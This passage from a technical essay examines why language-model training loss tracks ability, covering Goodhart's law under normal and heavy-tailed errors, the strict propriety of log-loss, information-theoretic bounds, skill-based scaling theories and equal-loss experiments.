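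Across all candidates, the correlation between the proxy M and ability G is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Half the variance in M comes from ability and half from error, so a candidate that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected ability of 2. The table shows what happens as selection becomes stricter.

| Candidates selected | Average proxy score | Average ability | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
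| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% by proxy | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |
| Top one in a million | 7.00 | 3.50 | 0.19 |

Average ability rises in every row, by half as much as the proxy. But the correlation among the selected candidates falls by more than half at the top 1% and keeps falling as selection gets stricter.

The correlation falls because the selected candidates have similar proxy scores. The standard deviation of M is 1.41 over all candidates but only 0.44 within the top 1%. For any given value of M, however, ability still varies as much as before, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. If ρ is the correlation over everyone and s is the spread of proxy scores in the group divided by their spread overall, then the correlation within the group is

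r = ρs / √(ρ²s² + 1 − ρ²)

The standard deviation within the top 1% of a normal distribution is about 0.31 times that of the whole distribution. Huang and colleagues found correlations of about 0.95 within each subject area. A proxy with that correlation overall would have a correlation of 0.69 in the top 1%.

"A measure stops being a good measure" can therefore mean either that raising the proxy no longer improves the goal or that we can no longer use the proxy to tell the best candidates apart. In this example only the second happens, and it happens gradually. A developer who always chose the model with the highest M would keep getting more capable models, but would often be wrong about which of two leading models was more capable.

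*Photons = Tokens* (2026) works out what selection achieves when the variables are normally distributed. Picking the best of N candidates raises the proxy by an amount roughly proportional to √(2 ln N), so going from a thousand candidates to a million increases the gain by only about 41%. However many candidates there are, a fixed share of the gain, equal to the square of the correlation, is real and the rest is wasted.

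*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional case doesn't resemble what Goodhart's original law was about, and that any definition that includes it becomes very broad. Goodhart wrote about a statistical regularity collapsing under pressure, and nothing collapses in the regressional case. So if regressional error were the only thing wrong with training loss, we should expect ability to keep improving, and the correlation would not be surprising.

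### Rare, very large errors

The outcome can be much worse when the proxy's errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law. Extreme errors are then uncommon but still frequent enough to matter, unlike in a normal distribution. Selecting for very high proxy scores may therefore yield mostly candidates with huge errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. For several distributions, they calculate the correlation between M and G among the top fraction α of candidates by M, as α shrinks towards zero. With normal errors, the correlation falls to zero, but extremely slowly.

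They then consider a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with errors that follow an exponential distribution. Exponential errors are memoryless, which means that if an error is known to exceed some value, the expected excess is the same whatever that value is. Past a certain point, stricter selection therefore raises the expected error but not the expected goal, and the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the selected candidates is exactly zero.

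With power-law errors, the expected goal value of the selected candidates rises at first as selection gets stricter, then falls sharply until they are no better on average than candidates picked at random. The correlation between proxy and goal among the selected candidates can even be negative. Suppose errors above x average 4x/3, and selection requires a proxy score of at least 10. A candidate with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, so the candidates who pass with that goal value score 13.3 on average. A candidate with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 9. Such errors average 12, so these candidates score 13.0 on average, which is lower than the average for the candidates with a goal value of 0.

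When the goal follows a power law as well, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal has the heavier tail, a candidate with a very high proxy score is most likely very good, and the correlation among the selected candidates approaches 1. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative, though perhaps only under extreme selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical examples, the harm appeared when around one in four million candidates was selected.

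Even when a proxy's overall correlation with the target is excellent, how much optimisation it will withstand also depends on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough guide that, with heavy-tailed errors, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation, can be counterproductive. This limit is about a third of the candidates for a correlation of 0.95 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, by their corresponding rule, one can select as few as about one in 50 billion before the proxy loses most of its value among the selected candidates.

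El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system for users who grow attached to whatever they have been shown. The proxy underestimated this attachment. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that did best on the goal scored 56,539, but the version that did best on the proxy scored only 986 on the goal. They don't treat this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a proxy can correlate strongly with a goal across a whole population even when the version with the highest proxy score does terribly on the goal.

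*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches similar conclusions by examining how the goal's expected value changes when one accepts only proxy scores above a rising threshold. It considers errors that are independent of the goal. If their tails are sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected value returns to what it was before any selection. If their tails are thinner than any exponential, the expected value rises without limit, provided that the goal itself has no upper limit.

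### Weak, strong and benign

El-Mhamdi and Hoang called a Goodhart effect *weak* when the correlation among the selected candidates goes to zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and *strong* when the correlation becomes negative. But with normally distributed errors, the correlation also goes to zero while the goal keeps improving. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) therefore based their definitions mainly on what happens to the goal.

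| Term | Expected goal under ever stricter selection | Correlation among the selected |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

The worked example with normal errors is benign under these definitions. In the power-law example, the selected candidates end up no better than random ones. This is strong by the 2024 definition because the correlation turns negative, but weak by the 2025 definition because the goal returns to its average rather than its minimum. The meaning of a claim that a proxy is subject to "strong Goodhart" therefore depends on which definition it uses.

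Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In the normal case, write a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. When the threshold m is high, the expected goal is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

Suppose the goal has a variance of 4 and the error has a variance of 1. If the two don't covary, the expected goal rises by 0.8 for each unit of the threshold. A covariance of 1 reduces this to 0.71, because more of each high score is error, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 1. The covariance between the proxy and the goal over the whole population is a + c, which is also the numerator of the fraction. So when the goal and error are jointly normal, a proxy that is positively correlated with its goal can become less informative among the best candidates,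 but selecting for higher proxy scores never lowers the expected goal.

Dependence matters more when the errors are heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The expected goal then falls towards zero, its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail of the error is thinner, the reverse of the usual pattern. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse case, in which selection drives the expected goal to minus infinity even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal. The errors in that case have heavier tails where the goal is worse, so the highest proxy scores come from the worst candidates.

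In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw the most pessimistic conclusion from these theorems. They argue that any training objective leaves out some of what developers want, and that the resulting error can grow in any of the many directions the objective ignores. Because nobody can write down the true goal, the tails of the error can't be measured and the breaking point can't be found in advance. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. On this view, the continued correlation between loss and ability is very surprising and perhaps temporary.

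The argument's flaw is that not knowing what happens in the tails is too little reason to expect bad results there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) more carefully warns that a correlation observed in one setting does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal, but adds that Goodhart's mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. Maier and colleagues are mainly concerned with human preferences, which are hard to define. Ability is easier to test, at least for tasks with known answers, so researchers can check whether it is still improving.

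### Whether training loss meets the conditions

How surprising the correlation is depends partly on how much optimisation pressure there has been. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximises an imperfect reward. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want, but a sufficiently limited agent can still improve on the present. If something similar holds for training loss, loss and ability may have stayed correlated only because the pressure has not yet been great enough to separate them.

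The two processes that lower the loss exert very different amounts of pressure. Picking the best of 400 designs falls between the third and fourth rows of the table of normal errors, and would weaken the correlation among the leading designs without doing much harm. Gradient descent is far more selective, and by this measure loss has been under enormous pressure for years. A randomly chosen setting of a network's parameters predicts text no better than guessing, and only a minute fraction of all possible settings would reach a loss of 2 nats.

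But the theorems don't apply directly to gradient descent. They describe drawing candidates from a fixed distribution and keeping those with the best scores, whereas gradient descent changes one model step by step and reaches only certain kinds of network. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open which distribution over parameters best describes a heavily optimised network. Without that distribution, we can't convert the number of training steps into a selection fraction like those in the table.

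The strongest published correlations come from models whose losses vary widely. Among models with similar losses, the correlation is weaker, as regressional Goodhart predicts. People surprised by the strong correlations may be comparing them with a prediction that applies only to the best models.

The relation has survived extrapolation, which range restriction does not explain. Each new generation of models has reached lower losses than any earlier model, and extremal Goodhart should appear at those losses. Yet Gadre's forecasts of average error, for example, held up well for a much larger model. If the relation existed only because of the particular models first studied, it would probably have broken down by now. It may still break down, since what a model learns in the last few hundredths of a nat above the floor could be quite different from what it learned before.

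The tails of the error are the least understood part. Loss would fail badly if some models had a far lower loss than their abilities would suggest. The notable outliers among Huang's 31 models went the other way and scored better than their losses predicted. This is mildly reassuring, but 31 models are too few to reveal a problem that appears once in a thousand candidates, let alone once in four million. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts to examine the tails of reward models' scores, and found the scores mostly consistent with thin tails. The same check on loss would require training tens of thousands of large language models, which nobody can do.

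The amount by which loss can overstate ability is also limited. A model's average loss cannot fall below the irreducible floor, so −L has a maximum, and a test score cannot fall below zero. The theorems about infinitely large errors therefore do not apply literally. El-Mhamdi and Hoang recognise a related point about tests of algorithms, which is that if the measure has no long upper tail, a very large error in its favour has to come from a candidate that is extremely bad by the true goal. For language tasks, this would mean a model that predicts text almost perfectly but can do almost nothing with what it has learned.

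Bounds make it less likely that lower loss would be disastrous for ability, but they do not rule out that lower loss would stop helping. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded quantity can behave in practice like a heavy-tailed one if its values become large enough. A benchmark average could also level off at 70% while loss continued to fall, without any extreme error.

The correlation is therefore surprising only under some assumptions. If errors are roughly normal, ability should keep rising while the ranking of the best models becomes less reliable, and researchers have found roughly this. It is more surprising that average ability has kept improving for so long if errors are heavy-tailed, or if what models learn changes as they approach the floor. In either case, it is somewhat surprising when a rare skill improves dependably, because the loss gives it so little weight. Much of this reasoning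 treats the gap between loss and ability as random error unrelated to ability, which is doubtful if predicting text and performing tasks require the same knowledge.

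## The case that the correlation is expected

Log-loss, another name for the cross-entropy that language models train on, differs from most proxies because we know in advance exactly what the best-scoring model would be like. It would give every token its true probability in every context, and no other model could match its average loss on new text. People who find the correlation unsurprising start from this fact. They add that a perfect predictor of varied human writing would have to be very capable. The last step in their argument, and the hardest to justify, is that a nearly perfect predictor should be nearly as capable.

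### Why only the true probabilities minimise the loss

A scoring rule assigns a score to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

Suppose that the next token is A with probability p and B otherwise, and that a model gives A a probability of q. Its expected loss is

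−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The derivative of this expression with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the loss has a single minimum, at q = p.

For a full vocabulary, the proof relies on the fact that ln x is never more than x − 1 and equals it only when x = 1. Setting x = q/p for each token that can occur, and averaging with the true probabilities, gives

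Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0

The left-hand side is the KL divergence with its sign reversed. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p for every token. The expected loss is the entropy of the text plus this divergence, so only the true probabilities minimize the loss.

Some reasonable-looking loss functions are not strictly proper, meaning that a model can minimize its expected loss without reporting the true probabilities. If the loss were one minus the probability of the right token, a model facing a 75% chance of A would do best by giving A a probability of 1. If only the model's top choice counted, giving A any probability above 0.5 would do equally well. Log-loss is strictly proper, as is the Brier score.

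Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, state the result for every context that occurs in the text, so it doesn't constrain a model's predictions in other contexts. They also point out that real networks cannot represent every set of probabilities. The small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, condenses each context into 768 numbers, from which it computes probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens. In such a model, minimising the loss only guarantees that certain weighted sums of the predicted probabilities match the same sums of the true probabilities.

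Even so, strict propriety rules out one kind of Goodhart failure. In the heavy-tailed examples, a huge error could give a poor candidate a higher proxy score than a perfect one. But an imperfect predictor cannot have a lower expected loss than a perfect one, so if the goal were prediction itself, perfect optimisation would achieve it. This applies only to new text, since a model that memorised a particular sample would have a lower loss on that sample than the true probabilities would.

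### What a perfect predictor would have to know

One argument for linking prediction to ability is that almost any challenge for an AI system can be posed as text, as Alan Turing noted decades before large language models existed. Forethought gives this versatility as a key reason why scaling worked, because a single measure of how human-like a model's text is could cover a very wide range of intellectual skills.

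In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues give two examples of text that takes knowledge or skill to predict. Predicting the next word in a conversation between two physicists takes a lot of physics, and continuing "2534 + 7261 =" takes arithmetic. A model could in principle memorise sums, but there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and a hundred times as many pairs of five-digit numbers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same point with a detective novel in a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. If the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page, predicting the name well requires following the plot and weighing the clues.

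The compression argument leads to a similar conclusion. With arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, a token to which the model assigns probability q takes up about −log₂ q bits. The length of the compressed text is therefore almost exactly the model's total loss in bits. Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 nats per token, on the corrected fit, is 2.84 bits. If a token averages four characters, which would normally take 32 bits, the model compresses text to about one-eleventh of its original size.

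Anyone decompressing the text would also need the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 0.14 terabytes, and its 1.4 trillion training tokens would compress from about 5.6 terabytes to 0.5. The model and the compressed text together take up less than an eighth of the original space, so the network must have learned regularities that recur throughout the text.

Researchers had long suspected that intelligence is fundamentally about compression and sequence prediction, according to Forethought. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has backed this idea since 2006 with a prize for compressing a fixed extract from Wikipedia. Describing a large and varied text briefly requires exploiting whatever produced the text. For example, the rule for addition takes up far less space than a table of 81 million sums.

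Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* makes the corresponding claim about learning, that neural networks absorb data and compute, generalise better as problems get harder, and show new abilities as a result. Gwern wrote it about GPT-3, a model OpenAI announced in 2020 that was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. To his surprise, the larger size did not bring the diminishing returns that many people had expected.

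The compression argument is stronger for the best possible compressor than for the networks that gradient descent finds. A model can compress text considerably by exploiting word frequencies, spelling and stock phrases, without following any plot. *Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli* asks whether a sophisticated network does anything more than count examples. Its tentative answer is that networks also compress, but apparently without gaining properties such as systematic generalisation. Huang and colleagues found that compression correlates with benchmark scores, which is evidence against such a pessimistic view, but the theory of compression alone did not guarantee that result.

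### How much a small excess loss can hide

Real models only approach the true probabilities, so the argument needs some assurance that a model with nearly the minimum loss makes nearly the right predictions. Pinsker's inequality provides one. Write TV(p, q) for the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of tokens. Then

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q) / 2)

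If a model's excess loss on a token is 0.02 nats, the distance is at most √0.01, or 0.1. So if the true probability that the next word is a colour is 30%, the model must assign it a probability between 20% and 40%. If 0.02 nats is instead the average excess over many tokens, the average distance is still at most 0.1, because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

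A model can do much worse in individual contexts than on average. It could have an excess of 1 nat in one context out of 50 and make perfect predictions in the other 49. Its average excess would be 0.02 nats, but the cap on its error in the bad context would be 0.71. Chinchilla's reducible loss was higher than the average in this example, at 0.16 nats, which would guarantee only that its average error was at most 0.28.

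The guarantee disappears over longer passages. An excess of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 100 tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then caps the difference between the two sets of probabilities at 1, which is the largest difference possible. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality is sharper for large divergences, but its cap of 0.93 is hardly better. With Chinchilla's excess, the Pinsker cap reaches 1 after only 13 tokens.

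Pinsker's inequality is still somewhat informative for spans longer than a single token but shorter than a whole passage. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses it to limit how well any test can tell the real next k tokens after a real opening from the model's. The limit applies to the gap between how often the test labels real text as real and how often it labels the model's text as real. With an excess loss of 0.02 nats per token, this gap is at most 0.32 for ten tokens and 0.71 for 50.

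A test that examines a long enough passage will eventually distinguish a model's text from a human's. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* describes an ideal judge who knows how probable each token is under both the model and human writing. When the judge reads human text, each token provides an average amount of evidence equal to the model's excess loss. At 0.02 nats per token and starting from even odds, the judge would need about 115 tokens to reach odds of ten to one that a human wrote the passage. But that evidence might come only from the frequency of commas, so a model can be easy to distinguish from a person and still be good at the tasks people give it.

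### A model that is 99% noise

The failure over long passages can actually happen. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a model with an excellent loss and terrible output. The model generates each document from a good predictor with probability 1% and from noise with probability 99%. It therefore gives any real document at least 1% of the probability the good predictor would, so its loss on the whole document is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, higher than the good predictor's.

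Over 1,000 tokens, a difference of 4.61 nats is 0.0046 nats per token, about 3% of Chinchilla's reducible loss. Yet 99% of the documents the model writes without a prompt are noise. The problem is just as severe for images, which Theis and colleagues were writing about. Even for images of 32 by 32 pixels, the losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats, so a difference of 4.61 would be easy to overlook.

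This is possible because log-loss is an average over real documents. The loss rises a lot if a model gives a real document too little probability, but only a little if the model puts most of its probability on nonsense, as long as enough remains for the real documents. If stored training images replaced the noise, 99% of the model's samples would look perfect, and the loss would again change by at most 4.61 nats. Theis and colleagues conclude that loss and sample quality are largely independent, and that people should test models directly on their intended use.

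The same paper also contains the best reply. Most applications give the model something to read first, and reading changes how much weight each component gets. After a real passage x, the weight on the good predictor is

1 / (1 + 99 × q(x) / p(x))

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the good predictor and the noise give to x. Suppose that the noise spreads its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens, at a loss of 10.8 nats per token, while the good predictor has a loss of 2. Each real token then multiplies the odds in favour of the good predictor by about 7,000. After one typical token its weight rises from 1% to about 98.5%, and after two it is above 99.99%. The first token of a document is harder to predict than most, so the shift might take slightly longer. A user who typed an ordinary sentence would almost never see the noise.

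The reply is weaker when the bad component is subtler. A fluent but confused writer might have a loss only 0.05 nats per token higher than the good predictor's, and the prompt would need about 92 tokens to make the two components equally likely. The reply also doesn't help with a model that predicts well after most prompts and badly after one unusual kind, because there is no better component for the weight to shift to. If the unusual prompts are rare, the failure barely affects the average loss, as with the skill that appeared in one token out of 1,000. The mixture example is a poor guide to how prompted models behave, but it does show that a tiny change in loss can accompany a large change in output.

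### Good answers among many attempts

For some purposes, a model only has to give good answers enough probability that they turn up eventually. In best-of-N sampling, for example, someone draws N answers from the model and keeps the best. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's suitability for this with its *coverage profile*, the share of responses in the data whose true probability is at least N times the probability the model gives them. A smaller share means better coverage.

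A low excess loss per token guarantees good coverage only for short responses. If KL is the total excess over a whole response and N is the number of attempts, the poorly covered share is at most KL / ln(N/e). For an excess of 2 nats and 1,000 attempts, the limit is 34%. With the same excess per token, a response ten times as long would have a total excess of 20 nats, and guaranteeing the same 34% limit would take about 10²⁶ attempts.

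Trained models can do much better than this bound suggests. When Chen and colleagues trained small models to solve graph problems of different lengths, the total excess loss grew in proportion to the length, but coverage did not get worse. They give a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 0.1%, and a model learns from 500 examples by copying the frequencies it observes. There is a 61% chance the outcome never appears, in which case the model gives it a probability of zero. Its expected loss is then infinite, even though it misses only one case in 1,000.

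Chen and colleagues prove that minimising log-loss tends to produce good coverage more generally. Each training example whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of N adds about ln N to the model's loss, so a model with many such examples cannot have the lowest loss available. The proof assumes that one of the candidate models matches the data exactly, and applying it to a task also requires that the data contain good answers reasonably often. The result provides a mechanism for the correlation that does not require the loss to reach its floor.

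The same experiments are also evidence against using the average loss as a guide. Coverage sometimes deteriorated during training while the excess loss kept falling, and the saved version of the model with the lowest loss did not give the best results when the model was allowed many attempts. Chen and colleagues got better results by comparing the saved versions in a kind of tournament designed to find good coverage.

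### From prediction to classification

Saunshi and colleagues tried to prove that low loss leads to good performance on one kind of task, sorting texts into categories. They first turned the task into prediction. To decide whether a film review is positive, for example, one can add "This movie is" to the end and compare the model's probabilities for words such as "good" and "boring". They call a task *natural* if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it with little error. For such a task,

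task loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

where τ is the loss that would remain with the true probabilities, ε is the model's excess prediction loss, and B is the largest weight in the sum. The remaining term, γ, measures how well the general text covers the text used in the task. It is 1 if the two have the same distribution and 0.001 if the task's texts make up a thousandth of the whole.

Pinsker's inequality limits how wrong the model's probabilities are, and the limit on the weights controls how much those errors can change the sum. Dividing by γ allows for all the excess loss falling on the task's own texts. With ε at 0.02, and both B and γ at 1, the second term is 0.2. If γ is 0.001, the term is 6.3, which makes the bound useless, because a classifier that always output zero would have a loss of 1 on one of the measures the theorem covers.

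Saunshi and colleagues note that a model's errors may be spread more evenly than in this worst case, and they prove a stronger bound for when they are. They also tested whether next-word probabilities contain the answer. Without a prompt, a simple classifier using GPT-2's probabilities for at most 30 relevant words identified the sentiment of film reviews correctly 82.6% of the time, compared with 67.5% when it used random combinations of all the model's probabilities. Adding a prompt raised the 82.6% to 85.4%. The theory predicts some benefit, since a prompt that makes the revealing words more probable lets the classifier use smaller weights.

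The theorem gives an upper bound on failure that falls as the loss falls. A model with lower loss could still do worse than one with higher loss, since both may be well below their bounds. Halving the excess loss also lowers the bound's second term by only 29%. The observed correlation is much tighter and more regular than the theorem requires.

### Combining skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, consider a much wider range of abilities. They start with a test sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" refers to the councilmen. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two groups has an excess loss of 0.69 nats when asked who feared violence, and similar misunderstandings will make it worse at predicting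 the surrounding text.

To turn this into a theory, Arora and Goyal assume that understanding any piece of text takes a fixed number of skills, k, drawn at random. They attach multiple-choice questions to each text and assume that a model's average loss on the questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary prediction. They also assume that the scaling laws hold.

Even when a model's average loss is low, its mistakes could in principle be concentrated on the texts that need one particular skill. Random assignment limits this concentration, because a small group of texts cannot contain most of the examples of many different skills. Suppose that the model makes serious mistakes on 10% of texts and that each text needs 16 skills. Arora and Goyal's inequality then guarantees that at least 80% of skills have mistakes on no more than about 24% of the texts that need them. With eight skills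 per text, the 24% limit rises to 31%, and with two there is no guarantee.

The theory also covers combinations of skills. Suppose we join the texts in pairs and count a joined text as a failure if the model fails on either half. This roughly doubles the failure rate, but halving the excess loss returns it to its original level. If each original text needs k skills, a joined text needs 2k, which we can treat as k pairs. The guarantee for pairs of skills after the excess loss is halved is therefore as good as the guarantee for single skills before. On Arora and Goyal's reading of the scaling laws, halving the excess loss takes about ten times as much scale, and another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four skills.

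Ten thousand skills form more than 400 trillion groups of four, so no training text could contain an example of each. A model that handled even a tenth of these groups would have to combine skills in ways that did not appear in its training text. This is a stronger reason to expect broad ability than repetition of familiar passages would be.

However, much of the argument depends on the assumption about the questions, which already ties excess loss closely to misunderstanding. Arora and Goyal prove that questions with some of the right properties exist, but the ones in their proof are artificial, since the task is to pick which of two long lists contains the next word. Random assignment is also doubtful for real text, where a proof that uses one advanced piece of mathematics is likely to use several.

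### Learning the most common skills first

Michaud and colleagues try to explain how models improve on the way to perfect prediction. They assume that prediction depends on separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called *quanta*, and that a network either has or lacks each one. They also assume that networks first learn the quanta that reduce the loss most, so a larger network has the same quanta as a smaller one plus some rarer ones. Finally, they assume that predicting text requires the k-th quantum with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1).

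Suppose that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the text calls on it. For a model that has learned n of them, the reducible loss comes from all the rarer ones. Adding up their frequencies gives

L ≈ a + C × n^−α

where a is the loss that would remain if the model had every quantum, and C is a constant. If each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters, doubling the size of the network doubles n, and the loss follows a power law in model size. If learning a quantum takes a fixed number of examples, the loss also follows a power law in the amount of data, with a smaller exponent of α/(α + 1).

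On this account, small improvements in loss can reflect many new skills, or quanta. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, a family of public language models. With that exponent, a model would need about 13% more quanta to cut its reducible loss by 1%, and about 4,200 times as many to halve it.

They first checked the mechanism on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, each of which was to work out whether three particular bits had an odd sum. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly. In language models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, though they concede that it may be simpler to assume that learning is gradual.

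They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest Pythia model's parameters affected its predictions of them. The sizes of the groups fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 the theory predicts. The difference is within their estimated error of at least 0.2, but a measurement this imprecise would also fit many other theories.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a more basic model, and suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, which fits the behaviour of individual tokens better. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* does not rely on skills. It predicts the exponent for data as γ/(2β), where γ describes how entropy falls with longer context and β describes how quickly the correlation between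 tokens fades with distance. Both are properties of the text, and the prediction closely matched the losses of trained models. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) likewise attributes scaling laws to the increasingly rare features of natural data, with networks acting as very general learners and compressors.

### What perfect prediction leaves open

Strict propriety and the breadth argument make a good case that a perfect predictor of human text would have nearly every skill that the text exhibits, but they do not determine how ability changes as a model approaches perfect prediction. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* describes a scenario in which models gain most of the abilities people want from general AI only in the last sliver of loss above the entropy of text. That sliver might be too small to detect without a vastly larger validation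 set.

Experiments on actual models show many abilities arriving well before that point, but log-loss alone does not explain why they arrive so evenly. In Michaud and colleagues' model, scores on a task rise steadily if the quanta it needs are spread out along the learning order, and jump if they are close together. This fits the observation that average scores improve smoothly while scores on single tasks improve irregularly. The explanation works only if the skills people test are spread widely through the learning order, which depends on what people write about and what they choose to test. Useful skills may be common in text because people often write about what they need to know. But some valuable skills are rare, and the theory does not explain why they should improve along with the common ones.

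The same total fall in loss can come from improvement on different kinds of text, so a theory of the loss curve would not settle this either. Arora and Goyal divide text into clusters, such as everyday writing, science and mathematics, but acknowledge that their theory cannot predict how fast a model improves on each.

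## Whether scale alone explains the correlation

Models with more parameters, training text and computing power have lower losses and greater ability. Scale could therefore explain the correlation between loss and ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but larger shoes don't help anyone read. If loss and ability are related in the same way, lowering loss by some means other than scale may not improve ability.

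### The common-cause argument

Scale alone could produce correlations as strong as the published ones. Consider a group of models whose scale has a variance of 1. Loss falls and ability rises in step with scale, and loss and ability each also vary for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 0.05. The correlation between them is then −1/1.05, or −0.95, about what Huang and colleagues found in each subject area. In this example, loss and ability are uncorrelated among models of the same scale, and a change that lowers loss without adding scale does not raise ability.

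Researchers' choices could hide changes that lower the loss without improving ability. If a team tries 100 changes that all lower the loss, but keeps only the 50 that also improve task scores, its published models will suggest that lower loss always brings greater ability. Some selection of this kind does happen, since Hoffmann's team chose AdamW partly for its downstream results. An automated search that selected changes by loss alone would not filter out the ones that fail to improve task scores.

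A model's loss only summarises its predictions, so lowering it requires changing the model. The practical question is which methods of lowering the loss also raise ability, and whether they raise it as much as added scale would.

Du and colleagues found that a small model trained for longer did about as well as a larger one with the same loss, which is evidence against the simplest version of the argument. Suppose that doubling the parameters lowers the loss as much as tripling the text. If parameters and text improved ability in ways unrelated to prediction, it would be a coincidence for those two changes to improve task performance equally too. But size and training time are both forms of scale, so this finding provides little evidence about changes to the optimiser, the architecture or the data.

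### What an equal-loss comparison can show

An equal-loss comparison tests whether models with the same loss are equally able. If they aren't, something other than loss affects ability, and researchers can look for it among the other differences between the models.

Comparing models with equal losses cannot show that lowering the loss is useless, because the loss doesn't vary. Two such models can differ in ability even if lowering the loss would improve both. The comparison also cannot show how often models with equal losses differ in ability, especially when researchers have built a pair to be as different as possible.

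Matching models by loss is also difficult because a small gap can matter a lot near the irreducible floor. A gap of 0.01 nats is trivial for models one nat above the floor, but for models close to it, the same gap could be most of what remains to be learned. To find out whether lower loss improves ability, researchers have to vary the loss using one method at a time and keep the rest of the training fixed.

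### Liu and colleagues' experiments

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared models with nearly equal losses on artificial text. The text came from a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a chain of hidden states that emits tokens), or Meta's OPT language models restricted to 2,000 common tokens. Because the team knew exactly how each text was generated, they could calculate the true probabilities and the irreducible loss, which nobody can do for ordinary English. The models had up to 730 million parameters and were trained, again with cross-entropy loss, to fill in a missing token from the text on both sides rather than predict the next one.

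For the grammar, the tasks were to identify hidden symbols in the tree of rules that produced a sentence. These symbols are analogous to syntax or sentiment in real text. The team used a *linear probe*, meaning they froze the model and trained only a simple classifier on its internal representations.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
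| Trained to spoil its transfer to tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models had the same architecture, with 235 million parameters. The second had an extra training objective that rewarded poor performance on the tasks while keeping the prediction loss low. It did worse on task B than a normally trained model with only 9 million parameters.

The lookup table is a hypothetical model that represents a sentence by the exact list of correct probabilities for each position. A large enough transformer could implement it, but the team calculated its accuracy directly from the true probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss but did worst on both tasks.

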